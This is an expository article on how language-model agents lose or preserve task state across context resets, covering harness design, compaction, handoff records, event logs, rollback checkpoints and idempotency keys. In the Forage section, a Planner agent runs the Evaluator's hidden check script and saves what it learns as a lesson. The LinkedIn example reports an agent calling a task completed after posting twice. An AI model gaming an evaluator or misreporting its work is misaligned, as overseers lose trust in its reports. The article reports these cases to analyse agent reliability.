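# Context Resets in Language-Model Agents: What Stored Task State Preserves and What Is Lost

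## What a context reset removes and what stays

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as repairing software or searching the web, with little human direction. The model only produces text. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the commands in that text, collects the results and calls the model again for the next step. At each step, the model works only from its context, which consists of the instructions, earlier messages, tool calls and results that the harness sends with the request. A context has a maximum size, and it can be lost in the middle of a task because a machine fails or someone deliberately clears it. If the task then continues in a new context, this is called a context reset. How much information about the task survives depends largely on where each piece was stored when the old context was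 lost.

### The agent loop

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes models as stateless. The model has general knowledge from training, but its only information about the current task is what the request contains. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds models, concludes that the system therefore has to reconstruct continuity at each call.

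Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness first assembles a prompt containing instructions written for the particular model, a list of available tools, a message about file permissions and network access, any standing instructions from configuration files, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to print a file. The harness runs any requested call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Each new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which is why the model can appear to remember a long session.

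Tool calls also change things outside the transcript. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, and that its closing message to the user may be a formality. The transcript and the altered environment both record the agent's edits, but only the transcript records ideas it considered and dropped.

The transcript is incomplete even before a reset. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) models the path from a tool's output to an agent's conclusions as five boundaries, at each of which the harness can drop information. A harness may shorten a long tool result by keeping only its beginning, which removes fields near the end however important they are. An agent may also delegate part of an investigation to another agent that computes something useful but never passes it on. A reset can remove only what had reached the context, and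 a successor that rereads the old transcript may find that a detail it needs was never there.

### Five ways to lose a context

A crash is the simplest case, and what it removes depends on what was on the machine that failed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of a hosted agent service in which the log of events, the harness and the agent's working files all sat in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then moved the log and the harness out of the container so that each part could fail separately. A crash still destroys the live context, but the log survives, so a new harness can use it to rebuild the context and resume from the last event.

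An agent can also lose context more slowly, as its window fills. He (2026) explains in *Context engineering*, a guide for developers, that tool results, the model's reasoning and the user's messages accumulate until they reach the limit of what the model can process in one call. The crudest response is truncation, in which the harness drops earlier messages, where the user is likely to have set out constraints. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a harness for personal agents, describes the result as an agent that contradicts its earlier commitments with no signal that anything has gone wrong.

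Most current harnesses use compaction instead, in which a model writes a shorter version of the history and the harness replaces the original with it. This removes only part of the context, but a model has to predict which part the rest of the task will need. Anthropic notes that the removed messages can be recovered only if the harness has stored them. In Codex's first version, the replacement was a written summary that a person could read and check. According to Bolin, the current version also includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Users cannot read that item to check whether it still contains a particular rule or decision.

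Builders sometimes clear an agent's context deliberately. In a post on harnesses for long-running applications, Anthropic describes clearing the window entirely and starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff, a text that sets out the previous agent's state and the next steps. Anthropic did this because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as the window filled. Compaction did not fix the problem, but a reset did, though everything then depended on the handoff note. When the engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early, and Anthropic called the resets "dead weight". A newer model can thus make deliberate resets unnecessary, but crashes and full windows still occur.

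The last case is handover to another model. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupt a coding agent, freeze its repository (the project's directory of code) and let a successor resume, in some runs with a different model. The successor may receive the repository with the predecessor's complete event log, or the repository alone. Even with the full log, the prompt changes, because harnesses include some instructions written for a particular model. In Codex, as Bolin notes, switching models replaces those instructions. An encrypted compaction item is presumably useless to another company's model.

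A larger context window prevents only some of this loss. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of agents on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can process at once, and whether a system retains information over time. These vary independently, so a model with a very large window may complete a whole task without compaction and still lose everything in a crash.

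### Context-resident and environment-backed state

Context-resident state is task information that exists only in the context and disappears with it. Environment-backed state is progress that the work itself leaves in the environment, such as an edit saved to a repository or a row added to a database. Persisted state is broader and covers all task information outside the context, including records kept to preserve that information. A session log, for example, is persisted state but not part of the work itself. The checklist in *StateAct* (2026), a system that operates desktop programs, is also persisted state. The system's harness stores the list outside the message history and reinserts it every turn, so compaction cannot remove it.

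How much a reset removes depends on the task. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares web research with software repair. In web research, the evidence is mostly in the context, because reading forty pages does not change the web. In software repair, the agent's progress is in the repository, and a successor can often finish from the files without any history. But according to the paper, the files do not hold prior decisions, rejected alternatives or unresolved next steps.

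That suggests sorting the contents of a context by what a successor would use them for. Five kinds of thing may need to survive.

Facts are what the agent has learned about the task and its surroundings, such as which function raises the error. A successor can usually find them again by looking, and the extra actions and tokens (small units of text) this takes are the rediscovery cost. Finished work in software is mostly environment-backed. Open commitments are things begun or promised but not yet completed, such as a temporary change to undo or a question to put to the user before release. Standing rules are limits that hold for the whole task. A rule in a configuration file returns with every fresh context because the harness inserts it, but a rule the user typed halfway through a conversation exists only in that conversation. Strategy is the chosen approach, the reasons for it, the options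 the agent rejected and the steps it planned to take next.

Surveys of the field classify agent state differently. Zhou and colleagues distinguish four kinds that a system may store outside the model: working context, episodic experience (what happened in earlier runs), semantic knowledge (what holds generally) and personalized memory about particular users. Working context includes open files, temporary variables, active hypotheses and partial plans, and they note that a reset or interruption erases all of it unless the system has stored it. Episodic experience includes failures and past decision points. Strategy therefore falls into two categories, although a single sentence of reasoning may contain both a plan and the failure that led to it.

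*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of state because it studies agents whose stored state shapes what they do over weeks. It includes remembered events, facts, preferences and skills, plus a ledger of open tasks, permissions, credentials, conditions that trigger later action, and external effects that have already happened, such as payments and sent messages. It also treats preferences as different in kind from facts, because an agent reasons over a fact but applies a preference as a standing instruction. This is close to the distinction between facts and rules above. The literature seems to have neglected rules, since only 72 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded deal with what permits a stored item to influence an action. Rejected options have no obvious category in the scheme. Its skills category covers plans that an agent stores after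 they have succeeded, which do little to help a successor that needs to know what failed.

### A failing test

Suppose an agent has to repair a failing test in a billing program. It changes the rounding function and saves the file. In a second file, it adds a line to print intermediate values, planning to delete it later, and saves that file too. To check whether the failure depends on the date, it runs the test with the clock set to a fixed time. The test still fails, so the clock is not the cause. The agent then tries a command that would empty the test database, but a permission check blocks it because other people use that database. At this point the context is lost, and a new one starts with the original request and the files, but no log or handoff note.

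| Item | Where it lives | What a fresh context can recover by inspection |
|---|---|---|
| The test fails | Code and test file on disk | All of it, by running the test |
| First edit: the rounding function | Saved source file | The changed lines, given an earlier version to compare; not the reason for the change |
| Second edit: the printing line | Saved source file | The line; not the intention to delete it |
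| The clock is not the cause | Old context only | Nothing, short of repeating the experiment |
| The database command met a refusal | Old context; the rule behind it perhaps in a settings file | The rule, if someone wrote it down; not the refusal |

Both edits remain in the files without the reasons for them. The successor may take the printing line for part of the repair and leave it in, because the plan to remove it has been lost. It also cannot tell whether the change to the rounding function was a considered fix or a guess. KC and Budathoki similarly note that when an agent has just edited code in response to a failed check, a successor cannot tell from the files alone what the agent tested, what failed or why the file changed.

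The clock experiment leaves no trace because it altered nothing, so even a more capable successor cannot tell that it was run. Let $x$ be the original request, $s$ the state of the environment and $h$ whatever handoff the successor receives. Apart from chance, the successor's behaviour can depend only on $x$, $s$ and $h$. Suppose one predecessor ruled out the clock and another never thought of it. If both leave the same $s$, and $h$ is empty, no successor can distinguish the two cases. The best it can do is repeat the test with a fixed clock, which takes an action or two here. In a longer investigation, it might have to repeat most of the work.

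A context reset can remove the record that a command was refused. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026) describes how the Codex harness returns a rejection to the model like any other result, so the refusal becomes an entry in the history. The permission message at the start of a fresh context restates the general rules on files, network access and when to ask, but doesn't list particular refusals. If a person rather than a written rule refused the command, there may be no record of it on disk. The circumstances that made emptying the database look useful have not changed, so the successor may well choose the same command. Trying it counts as a repeated refusal if the reason for the first refusal still holds.

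### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence support claims about what survives a reset. Builders' reports, such as Anthropic's account of its failed containers, can show which losses occur in working systems and which remedies engineers chose, but they seldom isolate a cause. Formal reasoning can show what no successor could recover under stated assumptions, as with the clock. Controlled experiments can show that a particular loss makes a particular difference, because they hold everything else fixed. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen and colleagues take tasks that an agent solved in three runs out of three, interrupt a successful run partway, and vary which model writes the shortened history. The same agent then continues from the same environment with only as many actions as the original run had left. Transcript studies, in which researchers read recorded runs, can show how a failure unfolds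 and how often it occurs in the sample, but they find only associations. Chen and colleagues also do a study of this type, marking failed runs for six kinds of error, including omissions and tentative findings that the summary presents as settled. A simulation in which the experimenter plants the refusals and chooses when the crash happens can count repeated refusals exactly under those conditions, but it cannot show how often those conditions arise in use.

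## How builders store task state outside the model

Builders usually protect against a context reset by having the agent write down its progress as it works. The notes can be very simple. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file (plain text with named fields). In his view, Google and Anthropic have mostly added reliability, security and monitoring to the same pattern. Designs differ in what the agent has to write down and how much of it goes into the next context.

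### A setup session and many coding sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, describes a design that many later guides repeat. Its engineers had asked Claude to build large web applications from a short prompt, such as a request for a copy of claude.ai. The harness already compacted the history whenever the context window filled, so in theory the agent could work indefinitely. But even Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of a production-quality application, and the engineers saw two recurring failures. First, the agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. The next session then had to guess what the half-written code was for, and spent much of its time getting the application to run again. Second, later in a project, a new session would see that much of the application already worked and declare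 the job done.

Anthropic's remedy begins with a session in which the model follows an "initializer" prompt to write a setup script (`init.sh`), a list of features and a progress log (`claude-progress.txt`). The model also makes a first commit in git, a version-control system that stores successive snapshots of a project's files. Every later session uses a different prompt, with instructions to make a small amount of progress and update the record. JR Academy notes that the initializer and the coding agent are roles that the same model can fill.

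The feature list for the claude.ai copy has more than 200 entries. Each describes something a user should be able to do, gives steps for checking it, and has a `passes` field that starts as false. For example, the entry for the "New Chat" button has five steps, from opening the main page to checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. The list addresses both failures because a session can take on one entry at a time and see how many remain. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the team chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it. Later sessions may change only the `passes` field, according to the notes in Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. Without that restriction, an agent could make the project look closer to finished by deleting requirements.

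The agent begins each coding session by checking its working directory and reading the progress log, the feature list and the recent commits. It starts the application with `init.sh` and runs a basic test before changing anything. It then picks the most important feature that still fails, builds it, tests it through the interface as a user would, commits the code and updates the record. A coding package on PyPI, the Python package index, follows the same pattern. According to its README, one session takes 5 to 15 minutes and a full set of 200 features takes many hours.

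These steps also address smaller failures. A session that reads the log and the commits doesn't have to investigate the project from scratch. The opening test catches faults left by the previous session before new code can hide them. Testing through the interface is necessary because tests of individual pieces of code can pass even when a user cannot complete the task. The commit gives the next session a working version to build on. Anthropic asks each session to end in a "clean state", meaning code that is orderly, documented and free of major bugs, so that a developer could start a new feature without cleaning up first.

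Ending a session at a feature boundary also reduces what a planned reset can destroy, because little of the work then exists only in the context. This doesn't help if a crash happens in the middle of a feature, and it does little to preserve information about failed attempts. The `passes` field is false both for a feature nobody has touched and for one on which three sessions have failed. An agent could explain the difference in the progress log, but the feature list has no field for it.

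### Clearing the context or shortening it

Anthropic's post on its deliberate resets followed in March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed them because it started to wrap up its work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". The term describes the behaviour, and the post does not investigate the cause. Compaction can leave the tendency in place because the agent does not start afresh. A reset depends on the handoff note, and it also makes the harness more complicated, uses extra tokens and adds delay.

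People who supervise agents may also prefer the note because it is easier to inspect. A developer writing at slhck.info (2026) used compaction a lot at first but found it hard to see what the tool had kept, what it had discarded and which assumptions had survived. The developer now prefers to write an explicit handoff document for a new agent, which also provides a natural point to pause.

Claude Opus 4.5 made the resets unnecessary, so the engineer ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into short "sprints". The model then worked coherently for more than two hours on a browser-based music-production program.

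The evidence is an engineer's judgement during development, not a controlled test of resets. The post compares a full harness with a single agent on one task, building a program for making retro games. The full harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a playable game, while the single agent's game did not respond to input. Resets cannot explain that difference because the full harness no longer used them, but it did add a planning agent, an evaluating agent and sprints.

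The November post called compaction insufficient even for Opus 4.5, but it was describing an agent with only a high-level prompt and no stored plan, so it need not conflict with dropping resets for the same model four months later. The March harness stopped clearing the context but kept the written records. A planner expanded the prompt into a full specification, and before each sprint the building agent and the evaluator agreed on criteria for finished work, including 27 for one sprint. These stored requirements were still useful even though clearing the context no longer was. When the evaluator later checked the music program, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required this.

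A feature list should help an agent that finishes too early because it mistakes partial progress for a complete product, but it may not be enough on its own for an agent that knows what remains and still stops as its context window fills.

### Rebuilding the context at every step

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, describe a system that does not wait for the window to fill. It rebuilds the context before each action, using the agent's workspace files and a short list of recent actions:

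$$c_t^{\text{bounded}} = g(\mathcal{F}_t,\ a_{t-k:t-1})$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the set of files at step $t$, including plans, results and generated code, and $a_{t-k:t-1}$ is the last $k$ actions, with $k = 10$ in the paper's implementation. The fixed procedure $g$ turns both into the text the model reads. At regular intervals, the system updates the plans and progress markers in the files and refreshes the context from them. To keep long documents out of the main context, a separate model call reads each one and returns only the answer to a question about it.

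Yu and colleagues say that this keeps the context bounded however long the task runs, but a fixed $k$ bounds only the list of actions, so $g$ must also limit how much it takes from a growing workspace. They also say that no information is discarded from the stored state, which is true only of what was written to the files. If an agent rules out an explanation at step 5 and writes nothing down, that action has left the window by step 16. The formula includes actions but not their results, so it does not specify whether the model would see that a recent command was refused.

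Unlike most builders, Yu and colleagues tested their storage method against an alternative. They gave agents 80 academic papers to read, summarise and score for relevance, and counted the papers whose summary contained at least one statement drawn from the paper's content. In a second condition, they replaced the file-based state with a compressed history.

| Model | Papers covered with file state: average (range) | Papers covered with compressed history: average (range) |
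|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 (15–80) | 3.2 (1–7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 (80–80) | 21.1 (20–25) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0 (80–80) | 27.7 (11–77) |

The difference is large for all three models. But this task suits file storage unusually well, because the saved summaries show which papers remain, and an agent can continue down the list without its predecessor's reasoning. The measure also doesn't cover the quality of a summary beyond that one statement. The result is good evidence that files preserve finished work, but it doesn't test whether they preserve strategy.

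### An event log with derived views

A file that agents keep rewriting can lose its history. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) avoids this with event sourcing, an established software technique in which a program stores every change as a new entry and computes the current state from the entries. The tool is for developers who switch between coding agents from different companies. Each agent keeps its conversations in a private log, so small programs copy the visible messages from each agent into one shared file, `activity.jsonl`. The normal workflow only adds to that file.

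The tool then generates shorter files from the log: a handoff for a new agent, a summary of the current state, a list of decisions and a list of tasks. Nobody edits these by hand. A new agent starts with the short files and can request part of the log, such as the last 20 messages from one agent or those that mention a given topic. The tool copies the messages and generates the files without calling a model, so no model decides what to leave out at that stage.

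Agents can't tell from copied messages alone which conclusions still matter, so they record decisions and tasks with separate commands. A decision can include a rationale and references to the messages behind it. A task can include a next step, and the agent can attach evidence when it closes the task. The paper mentions rejected alternatives in its motivation, but its example decision entry has no field for them, so an agent would have to put them in the rationale.

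The tool was used in its own development. The paper reports that in June 2026 the log contained 570 events, of which 562 were ordinary conversation turns. At most eight were recorded decisions and task changes. The paper takes their presence as a sign that agents used the commands, though only rarely.

The tool also leaves tool calls and hidden reasoning out of the log, so a refused command would appear there only if an agent mentioned it in a visible message. This is a serious omission for a successor that needs to know which actions were refused, although leaving out raw tool output reduces the sensitive material in the log.

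### Salvaging files and replacing the agent

*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes a harness for tasks where nobody knows in advance what a complete answer contains, such as listing every desktop graphics card NVIDIA has sold. One agent, the Planner, writes scripts that collect the data. Another, the Evaluator, estimates how much data exists and writes a script that measures coverage. Neither can see the other's code, so the Planner can't fit its scripts to the coverage check. Each agent normally keeps its context through up to eight rounds.

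When a session fails, for instance because of a network error or a full context, the harness first checks the disk for usable work. If it finds none, it starts a replacement agent with a summary of the earlier rounds. The summary is specific to the agent's role, so that a new Planner does not learn the Evaluator's methods.

Xie does not test the recovery method separately, but his runs show when salvage helps. On the graphics-card task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without notes from earlier runs used up all 15 of its turns in nearly every round. The harness recovered files where it could, but running out of turns still hurt several rounds. On a hard mathematics problem, 6 of 18 runs failed completely, all because the Planner filled its context with reasoning before writing any executable code. File salvage could not recover that reasoning because it was still in the context. The Evaluator saw only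 a round without results and could not tell whether the Planner was stuck or halfway through a derivation, and in some runs it ended the work at that point.

The paper has better evidence on notes carried between complete runs. After each run, the agents write down lessons for later ones. Xie gave Sonnet the lessons that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, had accumulated on the graphics-card task. One lesson was that a data source called TechPowerUp blocks automated access, and another was that using a prepared product list avoids errors in reading Wikipedia's tables. Across six runs with the lessons and six without, the lessons raised average coverage from 93.1% to 98.6% and cut average cost from \$9.40 to \$5.13. Without them, Sonnet extracted tables and then spent rounds repairing the errors, but with them it started from a product list and searched for whatever was missing.

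This suggests that a written warning about a dead end can change what a later agent tries. However, each run's coverage is relative to its own estimate of the total. The experiment also compared complete runs, so it does not show what happens when a context disappears partway through one.

### A sample state record

The layout below uses the failing test in the billing program to illustrate what a fuller record might contain. Experiments would be needed to tell whether a particular note format works better than another.

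```yaml
goal: Make the invoice test pass without changing the test
done:
  - Changed the rounding function (saved, not yet confirmed as a fix)
  - Added a line that prints intermediate values; delete before finishing
evidence:
  - Ran the invoice test after both edits; it still fails
rejected_options:
  - option: The failure depends on today's date
    reason: The test also fails with the clock set to a fixed time
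refused_actions:
  - action: Empty the test database
    refused_by: Permission check
    reason: Other people use this database
    holds_while: The database is shared
next_step: Compare the printed values with a calculation by hand
```

The successor uses the `goal` field to tell when the task is finished. The field also includes a limit, since an agent could otherwise make the test pass by weakening the test. The `done` field covers finished work and open commitments, such as the printing line that has to be deleted. It describes the files at one moment, so anyone who restores an older version of them must also restore the matching record.

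The `evidence` field lets a successor check a claim before relying on it. Yu and colleagues warn that an incorrect conclusion written to a file can spread to every later step, and Xie describes a real case from the development of Forage. A Planner found and ran the Evaluator's hidden script, then recorded what the script checked for as a useful lesson. Later runs inherited that lesson. A note of where it came from might have made the problem easier to spot, though an evidence field would not have prevented it.

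The `rejected_options` field keeps the successor from repeating the clock experiment. It should include the reason for the rejection, because a bare instruction to ignore the date would be hard to revise if the code changed. `refused_actions` should also include a reason, along with the condition under which the refusal holds. If the database is still shared, trying the command again would lead to another refusal, but if the project has since moved to a private copy, the successor can reasonably ask for permission again. `next_step` records what the predecessor intended to do next, which the files often do not show.

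The harness could fill in some of these fields automatically. It returns every refusal to the agent, so it can record the command and the stated reason. The model has to record dropped ideas itself, because it may drop them entirely in its reasoning, and the harness has no comparable way to detect that.

The designs above cover the six fields unevenly:

| Field | Anthropic, November 2025 | Yu and colleagues | dos Santos Filho | Xie, after a failed session |
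|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Feature list | Plan file | Conversation and task list | Task specification |
| Done | `passes` fields and commits | Workspace files | Closed tasks | Salvaged files |
| Evidence | Tests that can be run again | Validation logs | Note on a closed task | Coverage script |
| Rejected options | Progress log, if the agent adds them | Workspace files, if the agent adds them | Rationale, if the agent adds them | Summary, if it includes them |
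| Refused actions | Progress log, if the agent adds them | Last 10 actions, perhaps without results | Only if a visible message mentions them | Summary, if it includes them |
| Next step | A feature that still fails | Plan file | Field on a task | Summary, if it includes one |

### A compiler built over 2,000 sessions

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, from early 2026, is the most detailed first-hand account of a large project built this way. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. A short script started a new session whenever the previous one ended. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under \$20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, although it relies on an existing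 compiler for one stage on x86 machines.

Each session began in a new container with no earlier conversation. Carlini told the agents to keep extensive documentation and progress files and to update them often, because a new agent on a large project spends considerable time working out where things stand. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a shared folder, then deleted it when it finished. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks. This document resembles the `rejected_options` field, but Carlini does not report how often later agents read it.

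He spent much of his effort on tests that a newcomer could interpret. The tests printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context, and wrote the details to log files. Each error was logged with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that a simple search would find both. Late in the project, new features began to break old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped commits from breaking existing code.

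When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel while Claude's compiler handled a random selection of the files, so that agents could work on faults in different places. Better notes would probably not have been enough, because the agents needed separate problems.

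The project shows that a long series of fresh sessions can produce a large, working program. A lecture at UT Austin similarly concludes that the experiment proves a capability but does not make 16 agents the right choice for ordinary work. Carlini did not run the project without the progress files, so how much they contributed is unknown. He had tried the same project with earlier Claude models, but that compares models rather than storage methods. The token counts (2 billion in and 140 million out) do not show how many tokens restarting added, since a harness resends the growing history at every call and would use many input tokens in one long session too.

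Anthropic, dos Santos Filho and Carlini describe systems they built or helped to build, and none compares otherwise identical runs with and without the stored record. Yu and colleagues and Xie do include comparison conditions, but they also made the systems they tested, and their experiments measure coverage of a list. Measuring the effect of a document of failed approaches would require restarting the same agents with and without it and counting how often they try those approaches again. Carlini's runs could not provide this count for commands blocked by a permission check, because his script started every session with permission prompts turned off.

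## Keeping the stored record in agreement with the world

An agent that keeps careful notes can still leave a false record, because doing something and writing it down are separate steps. If the agent stops between the two, a successor that trusts the record may repeat a completed action or skip one that never happened.

### One payment, two orders

Suppose an agent has to pay invoice 118, for \$400, through an online payment service. It can record the payment either before or after making it.

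| Order | When the agent stops | Record | Payments made | What a trusting successor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then record | After paying, before recording | Unpaid | One | Pays again |
| Record, then pay | After recording, before paying | Paid | None | Never pays |

Neither order is safe, because the agent can't update its progress file and make a payment through an outside service in a single step. If the record and the payment were rows in one database, the database could make both changes together or neither.

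The usual remedy is an operation key, also called an idempotency key, which is a unique label that the agent attaches to every attempt at the same operation. The agent first saves a note that it is about to pay invoice 118, with a key such as `pay-invoice-118`. It then sends the payment with that key and updates the note when the service confirms. If the context disappears before that update, the successor finds a note of an unconfirmed payment. It asks the service whether a payment with that key exists. If so, it marks the invoice as paid, and if not, it sends the request again with the same key. A service that supports keys makes at most one payment per key, so resending is safe even if the first request arrives late.

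Checking without a key can fail if the check comes too early. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a test run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The publishing tool timed out, so the agent listed the account's recent posts and published again. The original request was still in transit and went through at the 90-second mark, which left two posts. The agent reported the task as completed. In another run, the same model gave its Mastodon post a key made from the project's name, the version number and the platform. It could then retry without checking, and the post appeared exactly once. These single runs illustrate how a duplicate can arise but don't measure how often it happens.

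A key that works for a quick retry may not work after a reset. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from four inputs:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent\_id},\ \text{action\_type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{timestamp\_bucket})$$

The hash turns the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and a rough time into one short key. A successor may have a new identifier, start much later or word an email slightly differently, and any of these would change the key. Saving the key before acting is therefore safer than computing it again. For services that do not accept keys, the paper falls back on retrying only after a check confirms that the action has not succeeded. This leaves a small window in which duplicates can occur, as happened with the LinkedIn post.

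The record also needs to distinguish refused actions, which had no effect, from actions that timed out, which may have had one. If the agent writes "failed" for both, its successor can't tell whether trying again would waste a step or send a second payment.

### What makes a checkpoint consistent

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* presents an algorithm that determines the overall state of a system of communicating processes while it is running. The processes have no shared clock, so they can't all record their state at the same instant. According to CSE138 Notes' *Snapshots of Distributed Systems*, a snapshot that contains an event must instead also contain every earlier event that led to it.

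Restoring only the agent's side after a payment breaks this rule. If someone returns the context and files to the moment before the agent requested the payment, the payment is still there but the agent's record of requesting it is gone, so the agent will probably request it again. Messages in transit matter too. The first LinkedIn post was in transit, so no list of published posts could have shown it.

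An agent's checkpoint is consistent if the context, the files and any outside state it covers all reflect the same moment. A harness can restore a file because it controls the disk, but it doesn't control a bank or a stranger's inbox. A refund is a new transaction that leaves the original payment in the history, and the recipient of an email may already have read it. Restoring a checkpoint can't reverse these effects, so the agent still needs a record of them after a rollback.

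### Rewinding context and files together

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a layer between agent and workspace that saves both at each model call. A checkpoint is a pair $d_t = (c_t, s_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context and $s_t$ the state of the workspace files. An agent that seems stuck can list earlier checkpoints, choose one and write a note about the failed attempt, such as which hypotheses turned out false and what else to try. The harness then restores checkpoint $k$:

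$$s'_k = s_k, \qquad c'_k = \text{Inject}(c_k, M)$$

$M$ contains the new note and any notes from earlier rewinds. The rest of the abandoned branch disappears from the context, so a rewind is a deliberate, partial context reset.

The harness reads tool results from before the checkpoint from its log instead of running the tools again, so a rewind does not resend earlier requests. The outside effects of requests sent after the checkpoint remain, but the restored context has no trace of them unless the agent recorded them in its note. A rewind also leaves smaller gaps inside the workspace. For example, if the workspace is a git repository, the rewind restores the files but not the repository's history.

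Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 ordered requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. A run ended in failure after five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. One group continued in place after a failed submission. Another restarted with an empty context, the original files and a written record of past failures. A third could rewind. "Progress" is the share of requirements that the final files met before the first unmet one.

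| Strategy | GPT-5.4: tasks completed | GPT-5.4: progress | GPT-5.4 mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue in place | 62.2% | 81.4% | 33.7% | 64.6% |
| Restart with a record | 78.0% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 64.5% |
| Rewind | 87.8% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 73.5% |

Rewinding did best throughout, although its lead over restarting in completed tasks with GPT-5.4 mini was small enough to be chance ($p = 0.10$ after correction for multiple tests). Restarting beat continuing, which is perhaps more surprising because a restart discards finished work. A clean workspace with a list of failures is sometimes more useful than a damaged one with a full history. However, restarting did worse than continuing on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, where restarting completed 70.8%, continuing 78.7% and rewinding 83.1%.

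One task from the main test shows what each strategy loses. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately malformed ones that it had to leave unchanged. The agent that continued in place ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. Its replacements did not match the originals, and it finished with 9 of 10 requirements met. The restarting agent recovered the original files each time but lost its repairs to the library, and it never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. The rewinding agent used the same wrong setting, but it then went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, noted what the setting had done and met all 10 requirements.

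The restart condition is not a fair test of handoff notes in general, because its record left out the agent's reasons and its next idea. The test software wrote that record from its own results: which requirement failed, the feedback, and which earlier requirements had stopped passing. A rewinding agent, by contrast, wrote its own note, so the comparison can't separate the value of keeping good files from the value of a better note. Zhuang and colleagues also set no limit on tokens or time, so the strategies were not compared at equal token use or running time. Their tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which favours a method that can.

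They then removed one part of the method at a time. With GPT-5.4, restoring the context but not the files cut completed tasks from 87.8% to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for agents that never rewound. The restored context described an earlier workspace, while the files still contained all the changes made in the abandoned branch. When the files were restored but not the context, agents completed 65.9% of tasks.

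Restoring both without a note gave 51.2%. The model always picked its most likely output in this test, so an agent returned to an old context with nothing added would tend to repeat its decision. More random settings might have made the note look less important. A note can also carry a wrong lesson back to the checkpoint.

### Telling the agent what changed

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to some outside services. In its example, an agent cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of the changes. If the harness restores only the local files, the report no longer matches the database.

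Planarian avoids this by routing every call that changes outside state through an intermediary program. The prototype handles database commands. Before a command changes any rows, the intermediary saves their old values in the same transaction, so the save and the change succeed or fail together. To save a checkpoint, Planarian waits for running calls to finish, freezes the agent's local programs, copies their memory and files, and notes the current position in the sequence of remote calls. A rollback undoes the calls made after the checkpoint in reverse order, then restores the saved memory and files.

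The intermediary rejects any call it can't make reversible. An agent could therefore update a customer's address but presumably not email the customer, so many ordinary jobs would need an exception. The guarantee also assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime.

Guo and colleagues also require context consistency, meaning that the agent must know how its environment has changed. After a rollback, an unaltered history still contains successful tool calls whose effects no longer exist. An agent reading it might look for a file that the rollback deleted, or skip a step it now needs to repeat. Deleting the history would remove the evidence of what failed, so Planarian keeps the history and appends a notice that a rollback took place, a description of the restored state, and the outcomes of earlier attempts from that point.

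AgentRewind instead removes the failed branch and leaves a summary. Its 65.9% result for files restored under an unchanged context suggests that a long history of abandoned work hinders the agent, but nobody has compared the two designs directly. Planarian's test on 50 database tasks measured only overhead. The test replayed recorded requests, and checkpoints and rollbacks added about 3% to the total time, which is acceptable. A replay can't show whether the notice leads an agent to better decisions.

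### Which version to resume

An accurate checkpoint may still be the wrong one to resume from. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe an agent editing a document. Checkpoint A holds an approved version. The agent then saves an experimental edit as checkpoint B, the edit fails a required check, and a later tool call crashes. A successor that remembers the task perfectly still has to choose between B, the newest checkpoint, and A, the only one that has passed the check.

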